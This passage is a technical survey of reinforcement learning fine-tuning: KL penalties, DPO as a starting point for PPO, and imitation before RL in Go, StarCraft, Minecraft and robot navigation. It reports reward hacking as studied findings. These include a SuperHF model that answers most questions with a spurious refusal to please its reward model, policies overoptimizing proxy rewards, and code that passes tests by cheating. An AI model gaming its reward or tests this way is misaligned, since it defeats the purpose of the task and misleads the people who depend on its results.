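The VPT team also trained the same cloned Minecraft agent without the KL loss. Progress stalled after about 100,000 of 1.3 million episodes. The agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, whereas the agent trained with the KL loss mined diamonds. The team attributes the failure to the agent forgetting later skills, such as making a pickaxe, while it learned to chop wood.

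This is strong evidence that a cloned start can be insufficient by itself, although the comparison used only one run of each kind, with different learning rates. The agent without the KL loss didn't learn to collect logs at the usual rate, so the team tried five rates and kept the best, about a seventh of the usual one. They suspect that the KL loss makes a high rate safe by preventing large policy changes, especially while the critic is still untrained. Part of its benefit may therefore have come from protecting the policy from a bad critic.

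The penalty had the opposite effect in a test by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They used a variant of GRPO with a KL penalty weight of 0.001 to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning through SFT. They then continued training from the resulting checkpoint twice, once with the same weight and once with no penalty. With the penalty, the policy moved back towards the original model and its accuracy on AIME 2024 hardly improved. They trained all their released models without the penalty.

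The formula for the optimum does not predict this. At b = 0.001 and with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, π* is practically the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. If the reference solves a problem 10% of the time, π* solves it every time, and its KL divergence from the reference is only log 10, or 2.3, over an answer of several thousand tokens. The policy could therefore have been both accurate and close to the reference. In practice it moved closer without becoming much more accurate, so the optimum may be a poor guide to actual training. Using the newer checkpoint as the reference would also have removed the pull back toward the older one.

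The two results are compatible. The Minecraft clone had skills that it wouldn't need until much later, so those skills needed protection. The reasoning model wrote complete solutions from the first batch, and its checkpoint had already improved on the reference.

In robot navigation, *Beyond Imitation* (2026) also reports better results after removing the penalty when fine-tuning a pretrained policy, probably because the robot could then adapt to obstacle arrangements that were rare in the demonstrations. But most of the robot's network was frozen, so the policy was still constrained in another way.

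Relaxing the penalty only where the reference model's predictions are uncertain may also help. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), a small model that had learned to add numbers was trained by reinforcement learning to add longer ones. Whether it got a sum right depended on a few critical tokens. With a standard penalty, its probability of getting those tokens right kept returning to the initial level. Weakening the penalty at those tokens let the model keep what it had learned, and it did much better from the same starting point.

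Qiao and Zhao's team tested a constraint without a cloned start. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to analyse data files by writing code. They minimised

γ × (SFT loss) + (1 − γ) × (reinforcement learning loss)

where γ is a mixing weight and the reinforcement learning loss comes from DAPO, the GRPO variant. They ran the following comparison without any SFT beforehand:

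| Weight γ on the SFT loss | Reward during training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell almost continuously |
| 0.2 | Rose with large swings, then collapsed |
| Fixed at a high value | Rose briefly, then declined as entropy collapsed |
| Faded from high to low | Remained stable |

The supervised loss stabilised training when its weight was reduced over time, but training collapsed when the weight was fixed at a high value. None of these runs started from a cloned policy, so the collapse must have come from the constraint.

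For the final model, Qiao and colleagues did use SFT first, and then reduced γ from 0.9 to 0.05. The model averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.4% for SFT followed by DAPO alone and 62.5% for SFT alone. The mixed method also applied the SFT loss to problems on which the sampled answers had all failed or all succeeded, which give DAPO no training signal. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra training on hard problems rather than from staying close to the demonstrations.

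### Rewards that are reliable only near their training data

The standard reason for a KL penalty in language models is that the reward comes from a learned model. A reward model trains on people's comparisons of answers, most of which resemble what the SFT model writes. Its scores for very different answers are extrapolations, and some will be much too high. Reinforcement learning searches for high scores, so it tends to find these errors.

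*SuperHF* (2023) gives an example from a supervised method that also learns from a reward model's scores. When asked how an ice cream machine works, the model trained without a KL penalty replied that the conversation could not continue because the content violated community standards. It gave nearly the same reply to almost every provocative test question, evidently because the reward model scored that reply highly.

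Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with PPO. They let a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, trained other reward models on its judgements, and optimised policies against those. The score from the trained reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score closely followed

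d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. This peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty from the same SFT start, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so a penalty that kept d near the peak helped, but no more than stopping early. At a given distance, the penalty raised the trained reward model's score without improving the gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to PPO's other settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 when training against a learned judge and found about as much reward hacking as with no penalty.

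The penalty can also help by keeping PPO stable. *SuperHF* varied only the KL weight in a standard PPO pipeline. The average reward was −2.86 with no penalty, −1.85 at a weight of 0.2 and −2.13 at 0.4. *SuperHF* attributes the low scores at small weights to unstable training. A separate test reward model produced these scores, so some of the gain at 0.2 may also come from PPO exploiting fewer errors in its training reward. The comparison somewhat favours the best weight, because the settings held fixed came from the best-performing run.

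### When a program checks the answer

A program that checks a mathematical answer against the known solution stays just as accurate as the policy moves away from its reference. Verifiable rewards therefore remove much of the original reason for penalizing that movement, and the penalty may do more harm than good if the policy starts with a poor habit.

Checkers also make mistakes. A programming test may accept code that cheats by handling only the tested cases. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that a KL penalty limits how much the policy changes but not the direction of the change. If two answers get the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy π* as under the reference. If the reference writes correct code in 10% of its attempts and cheats in 0.1%, π* still produces a hundred correct answers for every cheat. On a harder problem, the reference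 might write correct code once in 10,000 attempts and cheat once in 1,000, in which case π* produces ten cheats for every correct answer.

Even if the reward were perfect, there would be two other reasons for the penalty: it helps preserve variety and prevent forgetting. Korbak and colleagues show that without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers, or on a single answer if there is only one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that with b = 0, the objective doesn't include the base model, so nothing in it protects abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

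*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a KL penalty that applies only to how the policy distributes probability among correct answers. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by algebra in 6% of its attempts, by geometry in 4%, and fails in the rest. An ordinary KL penalty increases as the trained policy's success rate rises from 10% to 100%. The narrower penalty increases only if the 60:40 balance between the two methods changes. This seems a better match for verifiable rewards, since the reference policy's wrong answers are not worth preserving.

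### Current practice

Many recipes for training reasoning models now omit the penalty. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO, MiMo and Open-Reasoner-Zero among them. Open-Reasoner-Zero uses PPO and found that the penalty restricted the growth of the model's answers. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) also sets b to zero for its rule-based rewards. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements, so success doesn't require omitting it. Without the penalty, clipping still limits each update, but many small updates can carry the policy far from where it started.

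Other methods adjust the penalty during training. *ClaHF* (2026), which uses PPO with a preference-based reward model, raises or lowers b to keep the divergence from the supervised model near a chosen target. *REVA-PO* (2026), a GRPO-style method for writing chest X-ray reports, sets a separate penalty weight for each sampled report and reduces it for promising ones, on the grounds that a fixed weight can suppress useful exploration and still fail to prevent harmful drift.

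## Starting PPO from a preference-trained model

Language-model engineers often add a step between SFT and reinforcement learning, usually DPO, that trains the model on pairs of answers ranked by a person or another model. The resulting model becomes PPO's initial policy and often its reference policy. Teams that have built large models this way disagree about whether the extra step helps reinforcement learning.

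### What DPO's loss measures

DPO starts from the objective of PPO with a KL penalty, whose best policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/b) and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(y) = b log( π(y) / ρ(y) ) + b log Z

Here ρ is the reference policy (normally the SFT model), b is the weight of the penalty and Z is the total used for rescaling. They then assume that people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss for one pair is

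−log σ( b log( π(y⁺) / ρ(y⁺) ) − b log( π(y⁻) / ρ(y⁻) ) )

Training needs no separate reward model and samples no new answers.

Cloning the preferred answer would minimise −log π(y⁺), which falls only if that answer becomes more likely. DPO's loss depends on the gap between the two answers. Suppose the SFT model gives each of them a probability of 10%, and b is 0.1:

| | Preferred | Rejected | All other answers | Cloning loss | DPO loss |
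|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Outcome A | 20% | 10% | 70% | 1.61 | 0.66 |
| Outcome B | 5% | 0.05% | 94.95% | 3.00 | 0.49 |

Outcome B has the lowest DPO loss, even though the probability of the preferred answer has halved. About 15 percentage points of probability have moved to answers outside the pair, which nobody has ranked.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

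This doesn't happen if the policy stores a separate score for every answer. A small DPO update then raises the preferred answer's score by δ and lowers the rejected one's by δ, and the log probability of the preferred answer changes by

δ(1 − p⁺ + p⁻)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the two answers' current probabilities. This is never negative.

In a neural network the answers share weights, and *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows how that changes the result. A language model scores each token by multiplying the token's vector with a vector that represents the text so far. Suppose these vectors have only one dimension, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. To make the model prefer "No" to "Never", an update moves the text's vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. Each token's score then changes in proportion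 to the token's own value. This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also lowers the score of "No" and raises the score of "Yes".

Something similar happened when they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt. Averaged over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. In a more realistic test, they used preference pairs to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

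A fall in the preferred answer's probability can also be harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 99% to 3%, but the tokens that replaced it were other forms of the same word, such as "yes". *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell across a whole test set, but that fall alone doesn't show that the model got worse.

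Razin and colleagues trace the loss of refusals to preference pairs whose two answers the network represents similarly. Removing those pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding a cloning term to the training objective.

PPO can correct some of this damage because it samples the answers that DPO has made common and scores them. Common bad answers should disappear quickly, but good answers that DPO has made rare will return much more slowly because the policy seldom samples them.

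### Better first samples and fewer alternatives

Suppose an SFT model answers a maths problem in one of three ways. It may ramble without finishing (reward 0), use a routine method that works half the time (0.5), or use an unusual method that always works (1). The preference pairs rank the routine method above rambling and never include the unusual one. With a separate score for each kind of answer, increasing amounts of DPO have this effect:

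| Amount of DPO | Unusual method | Routine method | Rambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 19% | 80% | 0.11 |
| A little | 1.3% | 49% | 49% | 0.26 |
| More | 0.5% | 95.5% | 4% | 0.48 |
| A great deal | 0.05% | 99.9% | 0.04% | 0.50 |

The log probability of an answer outside the pair changes by δ(p⁻ − p⁺), so the unusual method becomes more likely while rambling is more common than the routine method, and less likely afterwards. A little DPO improves PPO's starting point in every respect. Much more DPO gives the highest average reward but leaves the best method about a twentieth as likely as it was before.

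Removing the rambling also helps because bad answers make mediocre ones look good by comparison. Under the condition Mei and Osband derived for self-trapping, the unusual method starts to gain on the routine one when it is at least half as common as rambling. Only the last row meets that condition, and there the unusual method is so rare that PPO would be slow to learn from it.

With b = 0.1, DPO's loss is still 0.34 in the last row and would keep falling if the gap widened further, so minimising it doesn't stop training at a good point. A real model shares weights between the three kinds of answer, so its probabilities wouldn't follow the table exactly, but the example suggests that the amount of preference training matters a lot.

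The choice of reference policy raises a similar problem. If PPO uses the DPO model as its reference, the KL penalty no longer pulls the policy back towards rambling, but it discourages PPO from recovering good answers that DPO has suppressed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that answers often get worse as a DPO model moves away from its own reference, so a heavily trained DPO model may be a poor reference for PPO.

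### Mixed Preference Optimization

Gou and Nguyen (*Mixed Preference Optimization*, 2024) used a DPO model as both PPO's starting point and its reference model. They worked with LLaMA-2-7B and HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. For every prompt, they sampled two answers from the SFT model and scored both with a reward model. They trained with DPO on the pairs whose scores differed clearly, about 20,000 of them, and then with PPO on the remaining 60,000 prompts, where the scores were close.

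They also tried the same DPO start with the SFT model as the reference:

| Method | PPO starts from | Reference policy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | SFT model | SFT model | 2.513 |
| DPO start only | DPO model | SFT model | 1.915 |
| Mixed Preference Optimization | DPO model | DPO model | 2.80 |

Starting from DPO was a disadvantage by itself. DPO on the clear pairs had already reached 1.907, and PPO added almost nothing when the penalty pulled the policy back to the SFT model. This is probably because the policy was penalised from the first batch for the distance DPO had already moved it from the SFT model, and the penalty's initial weight was high, at 0.4. The first two methods also differ in their prompts, since ordinary PPO used all 80,000.

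Changing the reference model from the SFT model to the DPO model produced the improvement, but it may have done so only by loosening the constraint. A policy that stays close to the DPO model can end up much further from the SFT model than ordinary PPO allows. Running ordinary PPO with a weaker penalty would test this explanation.

The reward in the table comes from the same model that PPO trained against, so some of the gain could come from exploiting that model's errors. But other judges also favoured the mixed method. GPT-4 preferred its answers to ordinary PPO's in 38.6% of comparisons and preferred PPO's in 22.4%. On 50 helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the mixed method 62.0% of the time and PPO 18.7%. The split of the data also mattered. When Gou and Nguyen trained DPO on pairs with a smaller difference in score, the final reward was 2.22, below ordinary PPO's.

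### Tülu 3

PPO with a learned reward has much the same objective as DPO. For the Allen Institute for AI's *Tülu 3* models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used the two methods for different purposes. They started from Llama 3.1 base models and applied SFT, then DPO on general preferences, then PPO with a reward of 10 for an answer that a program could verify and 0 otherwise. They divided the training this way partly to save compute. In an earlier test on preferences alone, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one.

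One experiment compared PPO runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, starting from a DPO checkpoint and from the weaker SFT checkpoint it had come from. The KL weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.1. In the reported curves, both runs reached the same level of reward on the training problems. With the same KL weight, the run from the SFT checkpoint moved further from its initial policy, and the run from the DPO checkpoint usually scored better on the test problems.

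The KL differs partly because a policy that already solves a problem more often needs to change less to solve it every time. A policy that solves it half the time has to move by a KL divergence of at least log 2, or 0.69, while one that solves it 80% of the time needs only 0.22. The KL for the DPO start also leaves out how far DPO had already moved the policy, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the final policy was closer to the SFT model.

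The equal training rewards suggest that the SFT model already had enough coverage on these problems, and that DPO mainly improved generalisation to new ones. GSM8K is easy for models of this kind, so the test provides little evidence about problems an SFT model almost never solves.

On the full set of benchmarks, PPO added little to the final DPO models. The average rose from 64.4 to 64.8 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 75.9 to 76.0 for the 70-billion one. For the 405-billion model, it was 77.5 after SFT, 79.6 after DPO and 80.7 after PPO. The gains were larger on the tasks that PPO trained on. On GSM8K, for example, the smallest model rose from 84.3 to 87.6. These figures don't show how starting from DPO affected PPO, because every model went through both.

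The largest model's MATH score fell from 63.4 after SFT to 59.9 after DPO, then rose to 67.3 after PPO.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the Allen Institute's next generation of models, includes a more complete comparison, but with an algorithm called OlmoRL instead of PPO. OlmoRL builds on GRPO but removes the KL penalty, raises the upper clipping limit, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, and discards groups in which all answers earned the same reward.

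The preference pairs were also unusual because no one judged the individual answers. For each prompt, the preferred answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model of the same family. By this stage, imitation had stopped helping. Further SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered a development checkpoint's average from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO with the same answers as the preferred ones raised it to 72.9.

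The form of the update could plausibly explain this. DPO raises the log probability of one answer and lowers that of the other, so what they share, such as the Qwen models' style, largely cancels out. The remaining update moves the model from weak reasoning toward strong reasoning. SFT instead trains the model to copy everything in the answer, including the style and any habits worse than the model's own.

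Ettinger and colleagues then gave the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 1,000 steps of OlmoRL, with and without DPO beforehand. The average covers ten benchmarks, five of which appear here:

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | ZebraLogic | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 57.9 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 60.6 | 75.9 |
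| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 63.1 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 | 82.3 |

The DPO start was 2.6 points ahead before reinforcement learning and 2.2 points ahead afterwards, so it kept most of its lead but didn't learn any faster. This is good evidence against a serious trap, at least over 1,000 steps, but it isn't evidence that DPO made reinforcement learning more effective.

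The DPO start's lead is also less certain than the averages suggest, because each result comes from a single run and a third of the gap comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On the other nine benchmarks, the average difference is 1.6 points. After reinforcement learning, the SFT start is slightly ahead on ZebraLogic and IFEval in the paper's table, by margins small enough to be noise, although the paper states that it never overtook the DPO start.

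The DPO model solved more AIME problems than the SFT model at every number of attempts tested, up to 32, even though it had lower entropy. It seems to have lost mostly bad alternatives, which is another reason not to rank differently trained checkpoints by their entropy. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a model for professional work, before reinforcement learning. Their DPO checkpoint beat the model it came from at every number of samples on reward@k, a counterpart of pass@k for graded rewards.

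### How much preference training, and on which pairs

Ettinger and colleagues found that as they added preference data, scores on ZebraLogic and on AlpacaEval, a test of chat answers, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled off or fell. The score on AIME 2024 kept improving beyond that point. The researchers therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune and stopped early.

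The contrast between the two answers in each pair also mattered. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, the Olmo 3 team first had GPT-4.1 rank answers from a pool of strong models. This did no better than their older preference data, averaging 55.4 against 55.5. Including weak models in the pool raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. This fits the advice of Razin and colleagues to choose clearly distinct pairs, although they measure how similar the answers are inside the network rather than how much they differ in quality.

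The DPO checkpoint with the highest score wasn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning either. Strong models tend to write longer answers, so DPO had taught the model to be wordy. When Ettinger and colleagues limited the difference in length within chat pairs to 100 tokens, the model scored lower after DPO, especially in maths, but higher after reinforcement learning, and training was steadier. They suspect that shorter answers made better use of the 8,000-token limit during reinforcement learning. If so, this reversal comes from the token limit rather than from a loss of coverage.

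### Llama 4 and the case for a light start

Meta reached a less favourable conclusion about preference training. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Llama 3 went through six rounds of SFT and DPO with no online reinforcement learning. For Llama 4 Maverick, Meta switched to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of the models, explains that both SFT and DPO can constrain a model too tightly, so that it explores too little during online reinforcement learning. It reports that this lowered accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and maths.

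Meta also removed more than half of its data, which Llama models had judged easy, and did light SFT on the harder remainder. For the much larger Behemoth model, it removed 95% of the SFT data. Meta used DPO last, to deal with occasional problems with answer quality.

The post presents this as a lesson from practice, without an ablation, and doesn't name the reinforcement learning algorithm. Meta changed the amount of SFT, the difficulty of the data and the place of DPO together, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from moving DPO. The warning deserves some weight because it comes from a team that trained very large models, but it is much weaker evidence than Olmo 3's comparison, even though that comparison used single runs.

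The two accounts don't directly contradict each other. Meta warns about what SFT and DPO can do in excess, while Ettinger and colleagues tested one carefully tuned amount of DPO. Their SFT stage was heavy, with about 2.3 million examples, and both of their starting points had been through it, so the comparison can't show whether lighter SFT without DPO would have done better still. DPO may have helped because so much imitation had left little else to gain from good answers.

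The two experiments also differ in their rewards. Gou and Nguyen used the same reward model to rank the pairs for DPO and to score the answers for PPO, so DPO prepared the policy for what PPO would reward. *Tülu 3* used DPO on general preferences and then PPO on verifiable answers, and DPO could lower a maths score that PPO then raised. An agreeable or detailed answer is not necessarily correct, so the more the preferences used for DPO differ from the reward used for PPO, the more likely DPO is to suppress something that PPO will need.

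The length of the second stage may also matter. A narrow start hurts most late in training, when the common methods have improved as far as they can. Ettinger and colleagues stopped their comparison after 1,000 steps, but they trained their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 2,300 steps, and its performance was still improving at the end. A direct test would start from one SFT checkpoint, apply several amounts of DPO, and run PPO from each until the scores stop rising.

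## Imitation before reinforcement learning in games and robots

Game-playing programs and simulated robots can start reinforcement learning from random weights, so experiments can compare a cloned start with no imitation. The strongest Go program used no human games. In StarCraft II and Minecraft, reinforcement learning from random weights made almost no progress. Most of the older systems used algorithms other than PPO, so their results are better evidence about which tasks need imitation than about PPO.

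### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional player at full-sized Go, started with behaviour cloning. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then trained a copy of the network further with a plain policy gradient. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it won more than 80% of its games against the clone.

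AlphaGo chooses moves with a tree search, which looks ahead through possible continuations and uses a policy to decide which moves to examine. The clone worked better in this role than the reinforcement-learning policy that had beaten it. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. Reinforcement learning still contributed to the final program, because the network that evaluated positions was more useful when it had learned from the reinforcement-learning policy.

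*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and used no human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This score is weak evidence against human data, because the new program also had a different network and learning algorithm. In a test on fixed training data, a more modern type of network added over 600 points of Elo, a rating on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the policy and position-evaluation networks into one added around 600 more. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, finished 1,446 points above the Lee Sedol version, so the network changes alone might account for most of the gap.

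AlphaGo Master is a much closer comparison. It had the same type of network, learning algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 Elo against Master's 4,858 and won their match 89–11. This shows that a program can learn to play Go at this level without human games. It only suggests that human games lowered Master's final strength, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board and the two programs may have trained for different lengths of time. Human games did affect how the programs played. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and then came to prefer variants that professionals didn't know.

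A random start works in Go partly because self-play always produces a winner. Two random players give the learner as many wins as losses, so the very first batch contains useful information. The search matters even more. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulated continuations before each move and trained the network to minimise

−Σ π(a) log p(a)

where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for it. This is the cloning loss with the search as the demonstrator. The gradient for a move's score is π(a) − p(a), so a move with a probability of 0.1% that gets 60% of the visits has a gradient of 0.6. For a robot arm that goes right once in a thousand attempts, the policy gradient was only 0.0002. The search also replaced a quarter of the network's probabilities at the current position with random noise, so that a move could get visits even if the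 network had nearly ruled it out.

PPO has no such search, so AlphaGo Zero isn't evidence that PPO could learn Go from a random start. DeepMind soon applied the method to other board games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). These games also have exact rules that a program can use to look ahead.

### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first used behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games, then an actor-critic method that, unlike PPO, learns from games played by slightly older versions of the policy.

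AlphaStar used the recorded games during reinforcement learning too. A KL penalty kept it close to the clone, and it often earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order of the first 20 buildings and units. Vinyals and colleagues added these uses one at a time in a smaller experiment on a single map:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
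| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot scores 418, so the agent trained without human games was still very weak after 10 billion steps. More surprisingly, reinforcement learning gained just 84 points when it used the clone only as a starting point, which by the usual Elo formula means beating the clone in about 62% of games. The KL penalty added another 380 points, and the rewards for human strategies added 140 more. Human games added 1,391 points in total, 871 from the cloned start and 520 from their use during reinforcement learning.

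According to the paper, a policy can get stuck on a decent strategy. If it has learned to fight with ground units, for example, switching to aircraft takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and any half-learned attempt loses more games than the old strategy. The penalty and the extra rewards keep the policy trying such alternatives until it is good at them. Imitation therefore changed which strategies the agent found as well as its score.

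Self-play was enough in Go but not in StarCraft II. AlphaStar chooses among roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, can't see most of what its opponent is doing, and has no search to improve its moves. The reward depends only on the result, and a player loses only when all their buildings are destroyed. Two players acting at random would probably draw most of their games and get a reward of zero.

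The experiment doesn't show that an agent without human games would have failed at every scale. AlphaStar's full training was far longer, but it started only from cloned agents, according to DeepMind (2019). By contrast, OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, another long game with hidden information, from random weights using PPO, and beat a professional team. But it had simplified rules and, as Vinyals and colleagues point out, hand-designed rewards. Those rewards gave it something to learn from long before it could win.

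### Minecraft from three starting points

OpenAI's Minecraft agent also earned a reward for each item on the way to its goal, a diamond pickaxe, but a random policy could hardly reach the first reward. The agent had ten minutes to make the pickaxe, which usually takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The first item is normally a log, and even an agent already facing a tree must hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row to get one. A policy that presses the button half the time succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

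*Video PreTraining (VPT)* compares three starting points, all trained with phasic policy gradient, a variant of PPO. One, the foundation model, was trained by behaviour cloning on about 70,000 hours of online videos. Another, the early-game model, is the foundation model trained further on videos of players starting a new world.

| Starting point | Total reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
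| Random weights | Almost none | Occasional sticks from breaking leaves |
| Foundation model | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
| Early-game model | 25 | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

This is one of the clearest cases in this section of imitation making a task learnable. The agent trained from a random start never learned to collect logs reliably, even after about 1.3 million episodes. The best agent mined diamonds in almost 20% of episodes, compared with 15% for people given the same goal. People made the pickaxe more often than the agent did, at a rate of 12%.

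The foundation model got stuck at a later point. It could build a furnace but never learned to smelt iron in it, probably because it almost never tried to, even when it had the materials. Its training videos included players smelting iron, but cloning them did not make the model do it often enough to learn from.

A more skilled clone can be a worse starting point for reinforcement learning. The team also trained the foundation model on recordings of contractors building a house. The resulting model made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model, and even some stone tools, whereas the early-game model made only 2.5 times as many and showed no new skills. Yet in preliminary tests the early-game model did better after reinforcement learning. Perhaps the recordings of contractors building with wood, sand and dirt narrowed the agent's behaviour to things that don't lead to diamonds.

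The need for cloning also depends on the controls. The agent used a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second and had to drag items in menus. DreamerV3, a later agent that learns a model of the game and trains inside it, collected diamonds from a random start, but it could craft an item with a single action.

### What a navigation robot learns from its demonstrations

The robot navigation experiments by Ramrakhya and colleagues use a version of PPO that runs on many machines. The virtual robot has 500 steps to find an object and earns a reward only if it stops within a metre of the object. PPO failed to learn when it started from random weights. When it started from a policy cloned from 77,000 human demonstrations, it reached 65.0% success on the test houses of a public competition, five percentage points above the best published result.

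Human demonstrations are expensive, and these took almost 2,400 hours to collect. The team therefore tried two kinds that a program can generate. A shortest-path demonstration goes straight to the object using a map of the house. A frontier demonstration explores systematically until the object comes into view and then walks to it. They gave each clone about 12 million steps of demonstrations. For a fairer test of the second stage, they also started PPO from clones that all succeeded about 48% of the time in training houses:

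| Demonstrations | Clone with 12 million steps | After PPO from matched clones |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 6.4% | 43.6% |
| Frontier exploration | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| Human | 64.1% | 66.1% |

Both columns give success rates in houses that the robot had not trained in. Before PPO, the matched frontier clone did slightly better than the clone trained on human demonstrations, but after PPO it did almost 15 points worse. So a clone's score before PPO did not predict how much PPO would improve it, and the way of searching it had learned from the demonstrations mattered more.

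A policy cloned from shortest paths doesn't learn to search, because whoever draws the paths already knows where the object is. PPO could raise the clone's success in the training houses, where it could learn the layouts, but much less of the improvement carried over to new houses. Frontier demonstrations do include searching, but they cover a house in the same way whatever the object is, whereas a person looking for a toilet heads for the bathroom.

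A further test used only episodes in which the human clone had failed. PPO from the human clone succeeded in 57.2% of them, compared with 43.0% from the frontier clone and 34.8% from the shortest-path clone, even though this selection worked against the human clone. The rise from 0% to 57.2% is inflated, because some of the original failures must have been bad luck. The paper presents the test as two sets of episodes, one favouring each rival, but by its own definitions they are the same set, which is why the human figure is identical in both.

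More demonstrations raised the final score but reduced the gain from PPO, from 10.1 points with 20,000 demonstrations to 6.3 points with 77,000. This is weak evidence that too much imitation limits PPO, because the clone trained on more demonstrations also had fewer failures left to fix. PPO removed a similar share of failures in both cases, 21% with 20,000 demonstrations and 18% with 77,000. Some failures were impossible to remove because the robot had found a correct object that nobody had labelled. These made up 27% of the best policy's remaining failures. A team with a limited budget could use 35,000 demonstrations, which gave 66.4% after PPO, compared with 70.4% for all 77,000.

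### PPO for diffusion policies

Many robots now use diffusion policies, which turn random noise into a motion through a series of small corrections. These policies are good at copying demonstrators who solve a task in several ways, but PPO can't train them directly because it needs the probability of the robot's motion to compute its ratio. A diffusion policy can reach the same motion through countless sequences of corrections, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is intractable, as *Fine-tuning Diffusion Policies with Backpropagation Through Diffusion Timesteps* (2025) explains.

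Ren, Lidard and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization*, solved this by treating every correction as an action. If aₖ is the partly corrected motion with k corrections still to go, the next version is a sample from a bell curve:

aₖ₋₁ ~ N( μ(aₖ, s), σₖ² )

The network computes the mean μ, and σₖ is known, so the probability of each correction is easy to calculate. PPO can then clip the ratio for each correction in the usual way. Only the finished motion earns a reward, and the advantage for a correction is

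γᵏ × (return − V(s))

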